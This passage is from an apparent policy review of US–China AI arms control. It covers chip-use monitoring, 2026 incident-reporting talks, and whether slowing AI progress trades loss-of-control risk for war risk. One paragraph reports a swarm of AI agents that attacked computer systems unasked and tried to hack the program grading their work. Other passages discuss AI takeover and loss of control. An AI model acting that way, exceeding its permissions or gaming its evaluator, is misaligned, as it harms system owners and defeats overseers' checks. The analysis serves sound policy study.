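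Katzke and Futerman also explain why a country might race without wanting to dominate. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should race. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even though some risk of Chinese cheating remained.

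### Checking how chips are used

Arms control often fails because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, but think a superintelligence project would be unusually easy to monitor because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add further evidence. A government could protect its secrets by keeping its military AI away from the buildings that inspectors visit.

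Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's training records and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the records were genuine. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site had taken part in a banned training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

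Sampling can't find chips that a country has hidden elsewhere. It is also better at catching a large training run than an intelligence recursion, because much of the computing power in a recursion would go to running automated researchers, which could look from outside like serving customers. Katzke and Futerman accept that monitoring would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

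### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe are much more pessimistic and say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that monitoring works best when outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is fairly easy to monitor, since an inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who examined a country's main AI models might learn both military and commercial secrets.

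Katzke and Futerman rely on the same theory as Vaynman and Volpe and largely agree with them about AI in general. They are more hopeful because they want to control only superintelligence, which would not yet be part of the economy. But the American companies closest to building it train their commercial models and automate their research in the same organizations, probably often on the same chips. On this point, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism fits the situation in 2026 better, at least until governments agree on how to distinguish a superintelligence project from an ordinary product.

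Vaynman and Volpe would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, rather than limit AI. Governments can choose to create such differences. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put missiles in underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground. Military AI could similarly carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and give reasons for its decisions that people can check.

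A cartel of leading states and companies would set these rules and offer others military AI technology in return for following them. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year in lost sales.

The cartel would probably do more to prevent ordinary arms races than preventive attacks on AI projects. A rival can't learn anything about recursive self-improvement inside a commercial laboratory from a watermark on a military drone. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that the cartel can work only if secret leads are short and cheating brings a limited advantage. Under those conditions, a rival would have little reason to attack anyway.

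### What governments had done by late 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit AI. In May, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for talks. In September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, American officials proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

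Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", its new name for all AI, so the American title of the talks doesn't mean they are about superintelligence in the usual sense. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

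In November Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump announced "joint guardrails" after his meeting with Xi that month.

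Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. She explains that they are not arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them, or provide for verification or enforcement. A close Cold War precedent is the 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

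On her account, the channel doesn't change the motive for a preventive attack, but it could stop a misunderstanding from turning into a war. If an American model broke into Chinese government servers on its own, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But Beijing would also learn from the warning that an American company had lost control of a powerful system, which is one of the things Beijing might attack to prevent. Each government therefore has a reason to stay silent about the most serious incidents.

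A channel also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Regular talks on less urgent matters might make officials more willing to answer in a crisis.

Agreements about AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than broader ones. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A Perry World House paper (2026) argues that further measures are feasible because militaries adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. The paper also describes serious obstacles, including domestic politics and the difficulty of adapting Cold War arms control to three major nuclear powers. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.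 Keeping humans in charge of launches would reduce the risk of accidents, but it wouldn't protect nuclear weapons from a rival whose AI could find them.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He hopes to negotiate it while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes Russia, which the American–Chinese channel leaves out.

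## Whether slower progress trades loss of control for war

None of the steps the United States and China had agreed on by December 2026 would slow AI down. People who want slower progress mostly want protection against loss of control. But slower progress also gives rival states more years to sabotage or attack each other's projects, so a war could cancel some of the safety gained.

### What the extra time is for

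The best-known recent case for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published in September. Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

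One of Amodei's reasons is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The incident is also a fair example of the benefit of gradual progress, since the AI failed alarmingly while it was still too weak to do much harm.

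Slowing AI progress can increase some dangers while reducing others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists and distinguishes two kinds of danger. "Step hazard" comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. "State hazard" builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use. Going slower adds months of state hazard, but researchers reach each level knowing more. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Three racing companies take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power they put into stronger AI, they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 4%.

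These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, going slower would only add danger. The model also leaves out war between rivals, which is mostly a state hazard because each tense year brings another chance of war.

### How rivalry uses up the time

Progress can be slow because the technical problems are hard or because developers choose to hold back. Both give the world more time, but only restraint relieves the pressure to cut corners. If AI is simply hard to build, two countries can race for a decade and spend nearly all of that time trying to catch up with each other.

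Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how racing damages safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less at every level of capability. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the result is bad. Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI would slow them too. That is partly true, but racing still leaves them less time with each model. Laws and treaties also take time to make, however capable the AI is.

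Some experimental evidence suggests that carelessness spreads between competitors. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a simple race. In each round, a player could move one step with safe development or one and a half with unsafe development. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a later setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but players facing maximums of 60% and 90% behaved much the same.

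In a further, unplanned analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also seemed more likely to choose it than those who were ahead, though this result was statistically fragile. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control would harm everyone.

### How much danger a state would accept

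Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that the highest acceptable risk of the first atomic explosion igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 33,000 times as high. If two countries each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19%.

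Hendrycks and colleagues place this exchange after Germany's defeat, when the race for the bomb was over. Compton's later account puts it in 1942, when the scientists feared a German bomb, and he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. So fear of a rival doesn't make everyone reckless. But calculations put the risk below Compton's limit, so the scientists could respect it without giving up the bomb. No comparable calculation exists for AI, and an official under pressure can choose whichever expert gives the lowest estimate.

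Strong evidence of danger could make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that share a risk of disaster that grows when AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be stable, and if it is high, only restraint is. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states, but warns that two countries that both expect a race to end in ruin may still race if each fears the other's head start more.

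A gradual approach should produce more warning incidents, and therefore more evidence, but the reaction to Amodei's essay shows that such evidence may achieve little between governments. The heads of several competing companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down. Within days, however, Trump called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump sees leadership in AI as a key part of the competition with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Beijing had its own reason to be suspicious, because the essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown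 plan a Cold War script*).

### Fear that a rival will lose control

A government may want to stop a rival's superintelligence because the rival would control it or because the rival wouldn't. Let m be the chance that the developer loses control. If it keeps control, let d be the chance that it dominates others. If D is the harm of being dominated and X is the harm from AI that nobody controls, the expected harm is

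(1 − m)dD + mX.

Suppose D is 60, X is 100, and an adversary puts d at 50%. An ally of the developer expects no domination at all, so for the ally d is zero:

| Chance that the developer loses control | Harm an adversary expects | Harm an ally expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 10% | 37 | 10 |
| 40% | 58 | 40 |

At 40%, the ally has more to fear than an adversary that considers the AI perfectly controllable. Britain or the Netherlands would be very unlikely to bomb an American data centre, but the Dutch government could stop ASML from delivering the machines that make advanced chips. An ally that shared this fear might also quietly help with someone else's sabotage, or at least not condemn it.

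Promises of good behaviour don't ease this fear, because a developer's intentions no longer matter once it has lost control of its AI. Evidence that the AI is safe would help, and rivals have good reason to share ways to make AI safe because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

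Sharing safety methods would not remove the other motive, the fear of being dominated. In the example, reducing the chance of losing control from 40% to zero removes all of the ally's fear but only about half of the adversary's. AI that reliably obeys its owner is also more useful for dominating others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some AI risks may therefore move in opposite directions, as learning that AI is unlikely to seize power could make catastrophic misuse by people more likely.

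### What an attack would do to safety

Attacking a dangerous project delays it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think even a standoff based on threats could postpone superintelligence and prevent many losses of control. But the victim would probably move its work to hidden sites, keep foreign researchers out and hurry to make up the lost months. Suppose a year's delay lets researchers cut a 20% risk of losing control by a third, to about 13%. If secrecy and haste then raise the remaining risk by half, it returns to 20%, and the attacker has risked a war without making loss of control less likely.

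Fighting may also change which AI systems governments are willing to use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that if better-aligned AI is slower or less capable, a state at war has more reason to accept worse alignment. It also allows for the opposite effect, because commanders may distrust an unfamiliar system when its failure could lose them a battle. A chatbot's mistake reportedly caused a false alarm in the American military over a Chinese ship. Officials caught the mistake in time, but the incident still fits the first possibility better.

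### The triple-risk argument

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence faces three dangers at once: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and somebody may lose control of the AI. Older arms races involved the first two. Countries race to avoid being overtaken, but at most one can win. Racing makes war more likely by creating fear and uncertainty about the balance of power. It also makes loss of control more likely, because developers have less time for safety, keep more secrets and find it harder to work with foreign researchers.

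Leopold Aschenbrenner had already offered a reply, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to.

The lead may also be too short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts it at about seven months, while Amodei wants a year or two. The United States could wait somewhat longer than that seven-month lead before being overtaken, because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy as it gets closer. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. But in the same model, some rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the danger to the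 world, because they slow the leader at a late stage, when the follower can catch up with highly capable AI of its own.

The triple-risk argument is therefore strongest against starting a race that the other side hasn't joined, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined this one. It is less useful for deciding what to do if a rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the triple-risk paper, say elsewhere that they are unsure whether a country should race in that case.

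### Whether the dangers add up or replace each other

If war and loss of control simply replaced each other, policies that reduced one would increase the other. Barnett and Scher's ratings of four possible futures mostly don't fit that pattern:

| Future | Risk of losing control | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| American race for dominance | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | Medium |
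| Restraint through threats of sabotage | Medium | High |
| International halt | Low | Low |

Only the two middle rows show a trade. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, but the pattern makes sense because haste, secrecy and distrust make both dangers worse. Anything that reduces them should help with both.

Time itself can still produce a trade. Suppose that fast development carries a 20% risk of losing control, each extra year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a third, and each extra year also brings some chance of a catastrophic war:

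| Extra years | Risk of losing control | Risk of either catastrophe, if war risk is 1% a year | Same, if war risk is 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| 3 | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 5 | 3% | 7% | 21% |

If the risk of war is 1% a year, even the fifth extra year is worth having. At 4%, two extra years are best, and five are slightly worse than none. The nuclear record makes a rate as high as 4% look unlikely, though rivalry over superintelligence might be more dangerous than past rivalries.

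The table probably understates the case for going slower. It assigns no war risk to the fast path, although a sudden shift in power gives the losing side a stronger reason to attack than a series of small shifts. It also counts war and loss of control as equally bad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that humanity could probably survive the other disasters AI might bring, including war, but not AI that permanently disempowered it. Anyone who agrees should accept more years of tension in return for a lower risk of losing control.

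The timing of the extra years also matters. Extra time early on is fairly peaceful but less useful, because the models are too weak to show how dangerous ones would behave. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the climb, which a developer at full speed covers in the last three of 18 months. Safety researchers would gain most from a slowdown then, but a rival would also be most afraid of what comes next. A leader that visibly slowed down at that stage could reduce the risks of both loss of control and war, because its rivals would be catching up and have less reason to attack. If it only appeared to slow down, or if its rivals didn't believe it, the extra months would mostly give them time to prepare a strike.

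An agreed pause also gets harder to trust the longer it lasts. Both countries keep adding chips, so a country that secretly resumed research later in the pause would progress faster. In Gan's model of agreements, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years. With less warning, each side has more reason to act on suspicion. In the main example, both countries do better by keeping the agreement for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A pause of several years would therefore need inspections that improved over time.

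### Fast or slow, hidden or visible

The effect of speed depends heavily on what rivals can see. The following comparison is an original synthesis of the arguments so far, and no single study has tested it:

| Approach | Time to act | Motive to act | Chance of correcting AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and hidden | Almost none, because the AI may be decisive before rivals hear of it | Weak if nobody suspects anything, but a nervous rival may attack early and without proof | Lowest, because few people can check the work and they have little time |
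| Fast and visible | Weeks or months, enough for a prepared attack but not for a treaty | Strongest, because rivals see a large and sudden loss of power coming | Low, because outsiders can raise the alarm but developers can't fix much in time |
| Slow and hidden | Years, but rivals don't know when to use them | Moderate and rising with suspicion, with a high risk of attacking a harmless project | Moderate, because developers have time to find faults but nobody outside can learn from them or insist on a stop |
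| Slow and visible | Years, for negotiation as well as for attack | Weaker at each step, but strong near the end if a sudden jump seems likely | Highest, because many people can study each failure before the next system arrives |

Of the four cases, slow and visible progress protects best against loss of control, and it is the only one that leaves time for a verified agreement. It gives an attacker plenty of time, but less reason to attack than fast and visible progress does. Going slower therefore seems more likely to lower the total danger than to replace the risk of losing control with the risk of war, as long as progress stays visible and developers use the time. Kreps's case for speed also assumed considerable openness, so she and the supporters of a slower pace at least agree about secrecy.

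Secrecy weakens restraint even when both sides want to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them. A longer delay before release lets the firm build a bigger lead before its competitor responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

The United States may already be moving from slow, visible progress towards fast, hidden progress. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and that American companies are keeping their strongest models to themselves. The first step of his plan would make some of this progress visible again. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so they can check its training as well as its finished models. Such evaluators might notice the start of an intelligence recursion long before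 a foreign intelligence service did, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them.
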